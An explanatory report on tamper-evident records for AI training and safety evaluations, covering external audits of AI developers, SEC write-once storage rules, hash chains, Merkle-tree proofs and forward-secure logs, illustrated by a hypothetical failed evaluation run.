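# Tamper-Evident Logs for AI Training and Evaluation Records

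## What must an AI development record prove, and to whom?

A tamper-evident log is a record in which anyone who checks can detect changes to earlier entries. Such logs matter for AI because the companies that train the most capable models also keep nearly all the evidence of how they trained them and what their safety tests found, and can change that evidence. Four techniques make such changes impossible, or at least detectable: write-once storage, familiar from US rules for stockbrokers; hash-chained logs, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it; trusted timestamps, in which an outside party certifies that a file existed at a given time; and transparency logs, which outsiders can inspect and verify.

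### The records and the people who rely on them

Developing a model produces lists of datasets, training code and its configuration, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Safety evaluations add prompts, transcripts of the model's answers and scores, and named people sign off on each release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, would also give auditors release checklists, incident reports, meeting notes and records of how a company allocated its computing power. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the operating-system kernel, the drivers and the base software image can all alter the numerical behavior of training, so someone who wants to repeat a run needs those details as well as the settings an engineer chose.

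The records also have to match one another. A clean test result is little evidence about the released model if the developer tested a different checkpoint. One remedy is to fingerprint the model when it is tested and compare that fingerprint with the one from the model in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method as close to production-ready. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting by the research organization FAR.AI, likewise treats proving which model version is running as feasible with current methods.

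External auditors will probably soon be among the most demanding readers of AI development records. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits.

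A board decides based on a file that its own staff prepared, and some of those staff may badly want the release to go ahead. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Regulators, whatever their legal duties, mostly see what a company sends them. Courts come last, perhaps years later, and want to know what the company knew on a particular day. An honest developer also needs a trustworthy record, because without one it has no good answer to a plaintiff who alleges that it doctored the file.

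### Run 614

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 evaluations in the week before a release. In run 614, the model writes working code for a serious cyberattack. The developer still wants to release on schedule. An auditor will ask for the evaluation file, which the developer could falsify in five ways.

1. Alter run 614 afterwards, so that a fail becomes a pass.
2. Backdate a test. The developer skipped a safety test, runs it a month after the release, and dates it to the week before.
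3. Show two people different histories. The auditor receives the file with run 614 as it happened, while the board receives a clean one. The name for this fraud is a split view.
4. Log a false result. The file has a pass for run 614 from the first moment, so nobody ever needs to change it.
5. Leave the run out. The file holds 999 runs, numbered 1 to 999, and every one of them is genuine.

Somebody could detect an altered run by comparing it with an earlier copy, a backdated test by checking it against a reliable clock, and two versions of a record by comparing the files given to different readers. But a result that was false when first recorded, or a run that was never recorded, creates no contradiction inside the log. Omitting a run violates completeness, the property that a record holds every event that belongs in it.

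### How far outsiders can check today

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outsiders had limited ability to check AI developers' claims. Most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. A few had deeper access, usually under confidential contracts that let the developer influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator could publish. Readers could rarely tell from published material the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer had softened or withheld a bad finding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* places "very little confidence" in a developer's self-reported results on their own.

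Access has since widened, but its extent is disputed. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton responded with a list of conditions. OpenAI then invited in several groups, including Apollo Research, which was to send six evaluators for four months. By early December, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterization. Whichever side is right, the developer decides which records the evaluators see.

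Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, and an auditor's chance of finding run 614 depends on the level. At AAL-1, the highest level reached in practice when they wrote, an auditor spends a few weeks with one system and largely accepts the company's statements. The auditor would learn of the capability only if their own tests happened to reveal it. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months and repeats a sample of the developer's internal evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results. But an auditor who draws 50 of the 1,000 runs at random has a one-in-twenty chance of drawing run 614, and the method still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

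At AAL-3, auditors have years of continuous access and detailed logs whose origin they can check cryptographically. The paper lists tamper-evident logging across the developer's whole infrastructure only at AAL-4, where auditors assume that the company may be lying. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

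All the cryptographic techniques for protecting records rest on a few small tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is one line or a year of transcripts. For example, the hash of a one-line file that reads "run 614: fail" might begin 7c1e. If someone changes the last word to "pass", the hash might begin b09a. (Both values are invented.) Anyone who wrote down the first value can tell that the file has changed, but not who changed it or why.

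A developer has no practical way to find an altered file with the same hash as the original. There are 2^256 possible hash values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and against a sound hash function no known method is much better than trial and error. Preparing both versions in advance and looking for any matching pair is easier, but still infeasible at about 2^128 attempts.

A digital signature ties a file to a person or an organization. The signer keeps one of two linked keys private and publishes the other. Suppose the head of evaluations signs the hash of the run 614 file with her private key. An auditor who has her public key can check that her private key made the signature and that the file is the one she signed. The check fails if a colleague later changes "fail" to "pass", but she can make the same change herself and sign again, and the second signature will be as valid as the first.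 Because the developer holds its own keys, its signature on a file is no evidence that it never signed a different version.

A commitment closes part of that gap. It is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes a record's content without revealing it. On Tuesday the developer sends the auditor the hash of the run 614 file but keeps the file itself because it contains working attack code. On Friday the auditor asks for the file, hashes it and compares the two values. If the developer rewrote the file on Wednesday, they differ. If a record is short and predictable, an outsider who sees the commitment could hash "run 614: fail" and "run 614: pass" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, and gives the auditor that number with the file.

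One commitment can cover the whole week. The developer lists the hashes of all 1,000 files and publishes the hash of that list. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, does the same job more efficiently. An auditor who receives the published hash before choosing 50 runs to repeat can detect whether the developer rewrites those records after learning the choice. This needs no new hardware and would strengthen an AAL-2 audit now, before anyone reaches AAL-4. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that records hashes and signatures while a model trains, so that a verifier can later detect tampering with the results. The prototype handles fairly simple models for tables and images, which take far less computation to train than frontier models.

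*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines the tools for a single record, an AI system's assessment of a grant application. A checker can confirm that the signature is valid, that the approved model, rubric and prompt were in place, that nobody has edited the output, that the application assessed is the one on file, and that a trusted authority dated the record before any dispute arose. If a developer did 1,000 runs and left one out of the file, the other 999 could all pass checks of this kind and the reader would still know nothing about the missing run.

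Everything here assumes that the cryptography holds. AI companies have recently discovered cryptographic weaknesses. On December 3, 2026, the White House repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As reported there, the statement does not name a particular hash function or signature scheme. A log that has to serve as evidence in court ten years from now should therefore allow its keeper to move to new cryptographic functions without losing the old evidence.

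### The record keeper as the adversary

Classic work on secure logs assumes that the machine keeping the log works correctly until an attacker takes it over, and aims to protect the entries written before the break-in. This approach suits an intruder who wants to erase the traces of an attack, but not a developer who has a reason to falsify the log from the first day.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) starts from the harsher assumption that the party writing the log is untrusted. In its model, clients create events, a logger stores them, and auditors check the logger's work. Only the logger writes to the log, and each time it adds an event it must sign and publish a new commitment to the log's entire contents. Auditors can then demand two kinds of proof: that a given event is in the log covered by a given commitment, and that a later commitment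 is consistent with an earlier one about the events both cover. At least one auditor must be incorruptible.

Under this model, a log can reveal tampering but not prevent it, which makes it tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Crosby and Wallach call it impractical to prevent the alteration or destruction of digital records while a malicious logger has custody of them. The developer can always wipe the disk that holds run 614, but it cannot produce a different file that matches a commitment the auditor already holds, and it would have trouble explaining why a file with a surviving commitment is missing. Write-once storage is meant to prevent tampering, but Crosby and Wallach noted in their conference slides that its security depends on the device operating correctly.

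Detecting tampering also requires someone to collect and check the logger's commitments. If the logger publishes a commitment after run 614 and nobody keeps it, the logger can replace the record of run 614 with a clean one and continue to run 1,000, issuing new commitments that all agree with one another. An auditor who arrives later will find no inconsistency. Only someone who kept the original commitment could expose the change. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass every commitment to the auditors immediately, and they hold that every commitment must have some chance of being audited. If the logger can work out which commitments nobody will check, it can rewrite the records they cover without being caught.

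This trust model is difficult to apply to an AI company. Crosby and Wallach distrust clients almost entirely, but they rely on them to behave correctly when they submit an event, and they concede that a malicious client could insert garbage. In their setting, the clients and the logger may be separate parties. When a developer tests its own model, the machine that runs evaluation 614 and the server that keeps the log normally belong to the same company, so the developer must be trusted to submit events correctly even though it has a motive to cheat. The log protects an event only after it has been entered correctly, and until then the developer can still record a false "pass" or record nothing.

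## What does write-once storage under SEC Rule 17a-4 guarantee?

A tamper-evident log doesn't stop the record keeper from changing an entry, and it relies on somebody noticing the change. Write-once storage, also called WORM (write once, read many), should prevent the change, because the system refuses to overwrite or erase a record until its retention period ends. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to store their electronic records this way since 1997, though it has allowed an alternative since 2023. The rule does not cover AI developers, but a developer that wanted to store its evaluation files this way would face questions that the SEC and the securities industry have argued over for nearly 30 years.

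### From burned disks to software locks

A companion rule, 17a-3, lists records that a broker-dealer must create, such as order tickets, trade confirmations and customer ledgers. Rule 17a-4 sets out how the firm must keep them and for how long. For example, the firm must keep business communications for at least three years.

When the SEC (1997) opened the rule to electronic storage, it had optical disks in mind. A laser permanently marked a metallic film on the disk's surface. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, which the agency's chair issued in 2022, compares this to burning a music CD, whose playlist could not be changed afterward. But the rule allowed any medium that kept records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". Firms also had to keep a duplicate and run an audit system that tracked the entry of new records,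 but not the reading of old ones.

A write-once disk protects the data burned to it, but a dishonest firm could burn altered records to a second disk and destroy the first. The rule also required serial numbers, which make this substitution harder because the firm would have to explain a missing disk or forge its number.

By 2003, firms wanted to use magnetic disks, which are rewritable. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted systems with built-in hardware and software codes that prevent any change and that nobody can turn off. In one such design, the system stores an expiry date with each record and blocks every attempt to alter or delete the record before that date, after which the firm may delete the record and reuse the space. In June of that year, EMC (2003) cited the SEC's interpretation in promoting its compliance product. In 2019, the SEC also accepted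 software-only locks.

The 2003 interpretation also ruled out some weaker protections. Passwords and approval policies do not qualify, because they make deletion less likely but not impossible. A system that stores only a fingerprint of each record does not qualify either. The SEC pointed out that the fingerprint would reveal a change, but the original would be gone. An auditor who holds only the hash of run 614 has the same problem, because nobody can recover the transcript from a hash.

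### Locks that an administrator can lift

Cloud retention locks apply the same idea to rented storage. The customer sets a retention date on a file, and the provider's software rejects any request to overwrite or delete it before then. The protection depends on who can release the lock early.

With some locks, an administrator with a special permission can shorten or remove the retention period. These locks protect against accidents and most employees, but not against a company that decides to rewrite its own records, since the company chooses the administrator. Other locks bind every customer account, including the most senior one, until the retention period ends. The 2003 interpretation predates today's cloud services, but its test is easy to apply to them. A lock that somebody at the firm can switch off only reduces the risk of erasure, and the SEC did not count that as write-once storage.

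A lock that nobody can lift still protects only the files the firm puts under it, and only for the period the firm chooses. A developer could set a 30-day retention period for its evaluation files and delete run 614 after that without breaking any lock. To address this problem, the SEC wanted senior management to approve how the system assigns retention periods, and it called it prudent to keep a record permanently by default if nobody has specified a period. It also required systems to be able to hold records for longer when, for instance, a subpoena arrives. A developer would need a long default retention period, because a lawsuit over a model may begin years after its release, and by then the developer may already have deleted files whose retention period had expired.

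### The case against WORM

The securities industry disliked the write-once (WORM) requirement from early on. In a February 2003 letter, its trade association objected that paper and electronic records were treated unequally (SIA, 2003). In 2017, several trade groups petitioned the SEC to drop the WORM requirement altogether.

Firms complained mainly that write-once (WORM) storage forced them to build a second archive only for compliance. A broker-dealer's working systems change with every trade, while the WORM copy is a snapshot that is hard to search. The brokerage LPL Financial called its WORM system expensive to build and maintain. Fidelity wrote that regulators' examiners usually asked for data from the systems where the records originated instead of the WORM archive. In the release that amended the rule, the SEC (2022) acknowledged that its staff do not normally ask for the WORM copy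 unless they suspect that someone has altered a record.

That exception is large. The locked copy is worth keeping even if it is rarely used, because it is there for when someone doubts the ordinary copy. But a firm with a perfect archive can still hand over an altered file if the examiner doesn't suspect it. An AI auditor could address this risk with little effort by comparing the working and locked copies of randomly chosen runs, whether or not anything looks wrong.

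The petitioners wanted to replace WORM with a general standard modeled on one that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had adopted. Firms would need "appropriate systems and controls" to keep their records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused. An examiner and a firm can argue indefinitely about whether controls are appropriate, whereas WORM requires a specific result that the examiner can test. To keep a testable result while letting firms use their everyday systems, the SEC added the audit-trail alternative. It lets a firm change or delete a record, but the firm's system must log the change and be able to recreate the original. An examiner can test this by picking a changed record and asking to see the first version.

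The Financial Services Institute objected in a comment to the SEC that the audit-trail requirement was itself a technology mandate that would hold back innovation. The SEC replied that it had specified the required outcome and let each firm design its own system.

### What the rule requires now

The SEC adopted the amendments in October 2022. Broker-dealers had to comply from May 3, 2023, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms. A firm may use WORM for all its electronic records, the audit trail for all of them, or one method for some and the other for the rest. The SEC suggests, for example, that WORM may suit emails.

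If a firm chooses the audit trail, the trail must carry time stamps and include:

1. every modification and deletion of the record or any part of it;
2. the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record;
3. the identity of the individual responsible, if there is one, since automated processes also change records;
4. whatever else the firm needs to keep the record secure and authentic and to recreate the original.

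Four more conditions apply under either option. The system must automatically verify "the completeness and accuracy of the processes for storing and retaining records". It must put serial numbers and retention dates on storage units where that makes sense, which in practice means on optical disks. It must be able to export records, with any audit trail, in both a human-readable and a common electronic format. It must also have a backup system, or other redundancy that gives at least as much access if the main system fails.

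The export condition would matter a great deal to someone auditing an AI developer. The SEC gives the example of a large spreadsheet delivered on paper or as a PDF, which examiners can read but cannot easily search or sort. A thousand evaluation transcripts in that form would take weeks to review.

"Completeness" in the verification condition means that when a record enters the system, all of it arrives. It doesn't ensure that every record is submitted, so if nobody submits run 614, the system has nothing to verify and raises no alarm.

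Suppose a colleague tries to change the result of run 614 from fail to pass. WORM storage would block the change, while the audit-trail option would allow it but record who made it and when, and let the auditor recover the original result. The audit trail's approach has an advantage for evaluations, where honest corrections are common. If an automatic grader misread an answer, for example, a reader can see both the mistake and the correction.

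The SEC designed the audit trail to give the same level of protection as WORM. It probably does against a careless employee, but it looks weaker against a dishonest firm, because the protection depends on a trail that the firm also keeps. The rule requires the trail to be complete and secure, but it does not require the firm to put the trail on write-once storage or give an outsider any evidence of it. Someone who controlled both the record and its trail could rewrite the two together. That would break the rule, but an examiner who arrived afterwards might see no sign of the change.

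### When does an evaluation record become final?

During the 2022 rulemaking, a compliance company asked the SEC when the audit trail has to begin. The SEC answered that the audit trail applies to the finished record that Rule 17a-3 requires, not to drafts that no rule requires the firm to keep. Its example was the blotter, a broker-dealer's daily record of trades, deliveries and cash movements. The firm's system may update the underlying information throughout the day, and the firm does not have to track each update. The SEC删 removed the phrase "and interim iterations of the record" from its proposal to make this clear.

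This works fairly well for trades because Rule 17a-3 defines the final record as an itemized list of all the day's purchases and sales. An AI evaluation has no equally obvious end point. Run 614 produces a transcript. A program then scores the transcript, a human reviewer may revise the score, somebody enters it in a summary table, and a sentence about it may appear in a published report on the model. If the final record is the summary table that a manager approves the night before release, everything earlier is a draft. The developer could change a fail to a pass before then, and the audit trail would not show the original fail.

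For evaluations, it would therefore be sensible to treat the transcript and first score as final as soon as the run ends, and to store any later correction as a new entry that points back to the old one. Runs that stop early need to count too. Otherwise, an engineer who sees the model starting to write attack code could abort the run and call it an unfinished draft. The drawback is a lot of clutter, since test software crashes often and most aborted runs contain nothing of interest.

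Rule 17a-4's storage requirement doesn't protect records that fall outside the rule, and broker-dealers still dispute which records it covers. The rule applies to communications that relate to a firm's "business as such", and the industry wants a narrower test after penalties of more than $2.2 billion for messages that firms had failed to keep. In its letter *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers, Investment Advisers* (2025), SIFMA, the main trade association, asks the SEC to drop the phrase and to exclude the inputs and outputs of AI tools from the communications that firms must keep. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the SEC put a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase on its agenda for October 2026.

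### Who vouches for access

From 1997, a broker-dealer had to have an outside party that could download its records and had promised in writing to help the authorities do so. The SEC wanted access to the records even if the firm had shut down or would not cooperate.

Firms came to see the third party as a security risk because it had access to client data. The SEC first proposed replacing it with a senior officer of the firm. The security company NCC Group objected that independent access to the records gives a firm a reason to cooperate from the outset. In the end, the SEC let firms choose either an unaffiliated third party or a designated executive officer to sign the undertaking. The officer may name up to two employees as stand-ins and up to three technical specialists to help, but remains responsible for what they do.

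Whoever signs the undertaking promises to give regulators the information they need to reach the records, and to download a record and its audit trail if the firm fails to do so. The undertaking covers only access, so a signatory could honor it fully while handing over a false test result. The choice of signatory would matter more for an AI developer than for a stockbroker. SEC examiners can use their legal powers if an executive stalls, but an auditor hired by the developer has only a contract, and would be better off if the signatory were an outsider who can open the archive.

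Companies that hold a broker-dealer's records must sign a separate undertaking. In the traditional version, the company promises to let the SEC examine the records and to supply hard copies promptly. Cloud providers objected that they could not promise this, because their customers control access and often encrypt the files. The SEC partly agreed but noted that the provider still runs the servers and can block access to them. Since the amendments took effect in January 2023, a provider may instead sign an alternative undertaking to help, within its ability, the SEC obtain the records and not to obstruct it. This option is available only if the broker-dealer can access its records without any action by the provider.

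The industry now wants to abolish the undertakings for cloud providers too. SIFMA argues that they discourage firms from adopting secure modern technology, and reports that some providers refuse to sign them. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* summarizes another of the association's arguments, that modern cloud systems prevent providers from accessing customers' data by default. That is a good reason not to ask a provider for readable copies, but a weaker reason to drop the promise not to obstruct, because a provider can keep that promise without reading any files.

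The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which examines most broker-dealers, has found contracts that let a storage company delete a firm's records if the firm stops paying. The SEC says such clauses are inconsistent with the rule. An AI developer not covered by such a rule would have to check its own contract, since a retention lock may bind the customer without preventing the provider from closing the account.

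### Run 614 in a locked archive

Suppose the developer sends the file for run 614 to locked cloud storage as soon as the run ends, with a ten-year retention period that no account can shorten. The next day, an engineer can't change the fail to a pass, and an executive can't have the file deleted. If the storage works as described, this is stronger than anything a tamper-evident log offers, because the original survives.

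If the developer sends the auditor a copy, the auditor cannot tell from the file whether it came from the locked archive or an ordinary disk. It is also unclear whether the lock was in force from the first day, whether an administrator could have lifted it, or whether the developer keeps a second archive with a clean history to show the board. To answer these questions, the auditor needs direct access to the storage account and a statement from the provider about the lock's settings and history.

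At that point the auditor is trusting the provider, which is usually reasonable because a commercial storage company has little to gain from helping one customer fake a test result. But Rule 17a-4 does not require the provider to be independent, and even an affiliate of the broker-dealer may sign the alternative undertaking. Google, for example, develops frontier models and also sells cloud storage. If it locked its evaluation files on its own servers, an outsider would again have to trust the developer.

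A commitment reduces this dependence. If the auditor has held the file's hash since the day of the run, they can check any later copy against it, regardless of where the copy comes from or who owns the servers. Write-once storage is then needed only to ensure that there is still a file to check.

Like a log, though, the archive protects a file only once it arrives. It preserves a false "pass" just as it would a true result, and it has no record of runs the developer never submitted.

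A developer that saves a false record to write-once storage takes some risk. If an employee later produces a screenshot of the attack code, the developer cannot quietly change the record to match, and the false pass will remain in the archive for the rest of the ten years.

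## How do hash chains and Merkle trees reveal a changed record?

An auditor who has the hash of run 614 can check whether any later copy of that file has been changed. Collecting a separate hash for every entry in a growing log would be tedious, so hash chains and Merkle trees combine all the entries so far into one hash. Anyone who holds that hash can detect a change to any entry it covers. A chain is simpler, but a tree needs far less data for each check.

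### A chain of four runs

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Entry 1 has nothing before it, so the log uses an agreed starting value for h(0), such as a row of zeros.

The table shows a log of four runs with short, made-up hashes. The last column gives the hashes that result if somebody changes run 614 from fail to pass.

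| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run 612: pass | 3f2a | 3f2a |
| 2 | run 613: pass | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| 3 | run 614: fail, later pass | d07b | 26f9 |
| 4 | run 615: pass | 58ee | a413 |

Suppose an engineer edits the record in entry 3 but leaves its hash alone. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 26f9 for that entry, but the log still contains d07b, so the auditor knows something is wrong at entry 3. If the engineer replaces d07b with 26f9, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because 26f9 joined with the record of run 615 hashes to a413 and the log still contains 58ee. She has to replace that hash too.

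After that, the chain has no errors. Anyone who holds the whole chain can rebuild it this way from any point onward. In a log of 1,000 runs, changing run 614 means computing 387 new hashes, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second if the records are short. An auditor who sees only the finished log can't tell the rebuilt chain from the original. To catch the engineer, the auditor must have received 58ee before she made the change.

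The hash 58ee covers all four runs, so it would also reveal an entry that was inserted, dropped from the middle or swapped with another. The hash 91c4 covers only the first two runs, so it is the same in both versions of the log and can't be used to check run 614.

### Removing the newest entries

The developer could also delete entries 3 and 4. The remaining two form a valid chain ending in 91c4, which looks exactly like a log whose last event was run 613. An auditor who holds 58ee would again notice, because no entry in the shortened chain has that hash. It also helps if the auditor knows how many entries the hash covers, so Crosby and Wallach tie each commitment to its position in the log.

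The newest entries have no protection until someone outside the company holds a hash that covers them. If the developer sends its latest hash to the auditor every evening and run 614 finishes at ten in the morning, staff can change the run's record undetected until that evening. Sending a hash after every run would shorten that window to seconds and add very little data, since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long. It would also show the auditor when the developer runs tests and how many it logs. The developer may not like that, but the auditor has good reason to want this information.

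### Keys that the machine erases

Early research on secure logs dealt with machines that could not send out their hashes continuously, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts a bank. If an intruder took over such a machine, the entries written since its last contact needed some other protection. Researchers wanted these logs to have forward integrity, which means that an intruder can't change entries written before the takeover without detection.

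Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, achieve this with message authentication codes whose keys keep changing. A message authentication code is a short check value that depends on both the data and a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combine changing keys with a hash chain:

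1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key.
2. For each new entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the chain's latest hash.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, then erases the old key for good.

The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can work out all the later keys and check every code. An intruder who breaks in after entry 700 finds only the key for entry 701. To change entry 614 undetected, the intruder would need that entry's key, which would mean reversing the hash function 87 times, and it is infeasible to reverse it even once.

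The intruder can still delete entries but can't write convincing replacements. Cutting off the end of the log also leaves a trace, because a properly closed log ends with a closing entry, and the intruder doesn't have the key to add one at an earlier point. But a crash would also leave the log without a closing entry, so an intruder might try to pass off the deletion as an accident.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with its own key and build the chain from the encrypted entries. The trusted machine can give a reviewer the keys for certain types of entry, which lets the reviewer verify the whole chain but read only those entries. An AI developer could use this to let an auditor check the entire log without seeing the attack code from run 614.

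### When the developer is the intruder

Schneier and Kelsey state that nothing can protect the entries written after a break-in, and a developer that means to falsify its own log controls the machine from entry 1. The developer can copy the starting key before the machine erases it. Months later, it can use the copy to derive the key for entry 614, change the result to a pass and compute new codes for that entry and all the later ones. The new codes will be valid because it used the right keys. Special hardware that prevents the keys from being read would help, but the developer usually owns the hardware and has unlimited, unsupervised access to it.

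The method is still useful inside the company. An employee who obtains administrator rights the day after run 614 could not rewrite the result unnoticed, as long as the machine had erased its old keys and the employee could not access the trusted machine. That might reassure a board worried about its own staff, but it shouldn't reassure an outside auditor.

An AI developer also needs the method less than the owner of an electronic wallet does. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine can send each entry there as soon as the entry is written. Data centers have such connections. If confidentiality is a concern, the developer can send the auditor only the hashes.

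Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several logging machines record one another's latest hashes. A developer that owns all the machines can rewrite all the logs together, but if two rival developers exchanged hashes, neither could rewrite its log without contradicting an entry in the other's.

### From a chain to a tree

A hash chain takes more work to check as it grows. To prove that run 614 is in a chain that ends at run 1,000, the developer has to supply the hash of entry 613, the record of run 614 and all 386 records after it. If the chain links hashes of records instead of full records, the developer can supply hashes in place of the 386 later records. Crosby and Wallach conclude that chains are practical only when there are few events or when every auditor receives every event anyway.

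A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until only one hash remains at the top. That top hash is the tree head, and the log's operator normally signs it. An exact definition comes from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, also known as RFC 9162. It is an experimental specification for public logs of web certificates, the files that browsers use to check a website's identity, but the tree works for any kind of record. It has two rules:

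- For a single record, the hash is H(0x00 || record).
- For a longer list, split the list in two. The left part contains k records, where k is the largest power of two smaller than the length of the list. Compute the hash of each part by the same rules, then combine them as H(0x01 || left hash || right hash).

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that mark whether the hash input is a record or a pair of hashes. Without them, a developer could present two different logs with the same tree head. Suppose the two hashes just below the top are k and l, so the tree head is H(k || l). The developer could claim that the log contains only one record, the string k || l, whose hash would match the tree head. That record would be gibberish, but an automatic checker might still accept it. With the prefixes, the record would hash to H(0x00 || k || l), which doesn't match the tree head, H(0x01 ||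 k || l).

For example, a log might store runs 611 to 617 as seven records, d0 to d6, so run 614 is d3. The largest power of two below seven is four, so the first split puts four records on the left and three on the right.

```
            top
         /        \
      k              l
    /   \          /   \
  g       h       i     |
 / \     / \     / \    |
a   b   c   d   e   f   j
|   |   |   |   |   |   |
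d0  d1  d2  d3  d4  d5  d6
```

Laurie and colleagues use these letters. The plain letter d is the hash of record d3, and j is the hash of d6, which has no partner at the lowest level.

### Checking that run 614 is in the log

An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that a record is in the log with a given tree head. For d3, the proof is [c, g, l]. An auditor who has the tree head receives the record, its position in the log and these three hashes, and computes:

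1. d = H(0x00 || d3)
2. h = H(0x01 || c || d)
3. k = H(0x01 || g || h)
4. top = H(0x01 || k || l)

If the last result equals the tree head, run 614 is the fourth record in the log. The auditor can check this without seeing the other six records. If the developer hands over a version of d3 that reads "pass", d changes, and so do h, k and the top hash, which no longer matches the tree head.

The developer supplies c, g and l, so it might try to choose false values that make the altered record produce the correct tree head. To do that, it would need to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. The auditor has to get the tree head in advance, because a developer that can also choose the head can build a valid tree around the altered record.

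### Checking that old entries are still there

A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the tree head when the log held only d0, d1 and d2. By the definition, that earlier head was H(0x01 || g || c), because three records split into two and one. The log has now grown to seven records, and the developer sends the proof [c, d, g, l]. The auditor computes:

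1. H(0x01 || g || c), which must equal the old tree head
2. h = H(0x01 || c || d)
3. k = H(0x01 || g || h)
4. H(0x01 || k || l), which must equal the new tree head

The calculation uses the same g and c for both heads. Since g fixes d0 and d1, and c fixes d2, the first three records must be the same in both logs.

The proof contains d, the hash of run 614, but it does not show whether anybody has changed that run since it finished. The auditor's old head predates run 614's entry in the log, so the developer could have changed the run's result from fail to pass before building the seven-record tree. To detect a change to run 614, the auditor needs a head created after the run entered the log and before anyone changed the run's record.

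Consistency proofs can be even shorter when the old log fills a complete branch of the tree. For a log that grew from four records to seven, the proof is just [l]. The auditor already has the old tree head, k, and can compute the new one as H(0x01 || k || l). The value of k stays the same however many records the developer adds later.

For run 614 in a log of 1,000, the inclusion proof contains ten hashes, the most that any record in a log of that size needs. With SHA-256, that is 320 bytes. A hash chain would need 387 hashes for the same run, or about 12 kilobytes, which is also manageable. The difference matters for large logs, because each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the longest inclusion proof. A log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes per inclusion proof, and consistency proofs may need one more.

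### What it costs to run

Crosby and Wallach built a prototype of their version, the history tree. Laurie and colleagues describe it as essentially the same as their own tree except in how it handles incomplete trees. Crosby and Wallach collected four million log messages from 13 servers in their department over 106 hours, then fed them into the prototype 20 times to make a log of 80 million events.

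The proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes. With a hash chain, the logger would have had to send an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one core of an ordinary processor of the time, while the department's real servers produced about ten a second. At the prototype's speed, logging a week's 1,000 evaluations would take less than a second, excluding the time to hash long transcripts.

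Signing took 83% of the processing time because the prototype signed a new commitment after every event. The prototype could add 10,500 events a second if other processors did the signing. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 14 gigabytes of messages. It used about 170 bytes per event, which is a lot for a one-line server message but trivial for the transcript of an AI evaluation.

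Looking up old events was the slow part. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 a second when it had to fetch events scattered across the disk. Modern storage would probably be much faster, but 32 a second is already plenty for an auditor checking 50 runs.

The prototype used the hash function SHA-1. Researchers have since found two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a log built now should use a stronger function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long instead of 20, so the proofs would be somewhat larger.

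The signatures need more thought because AI companies have recently found cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla understands the advance to affect at least one widely used public-key system, though nobody has shared the discovery with Mozilla.

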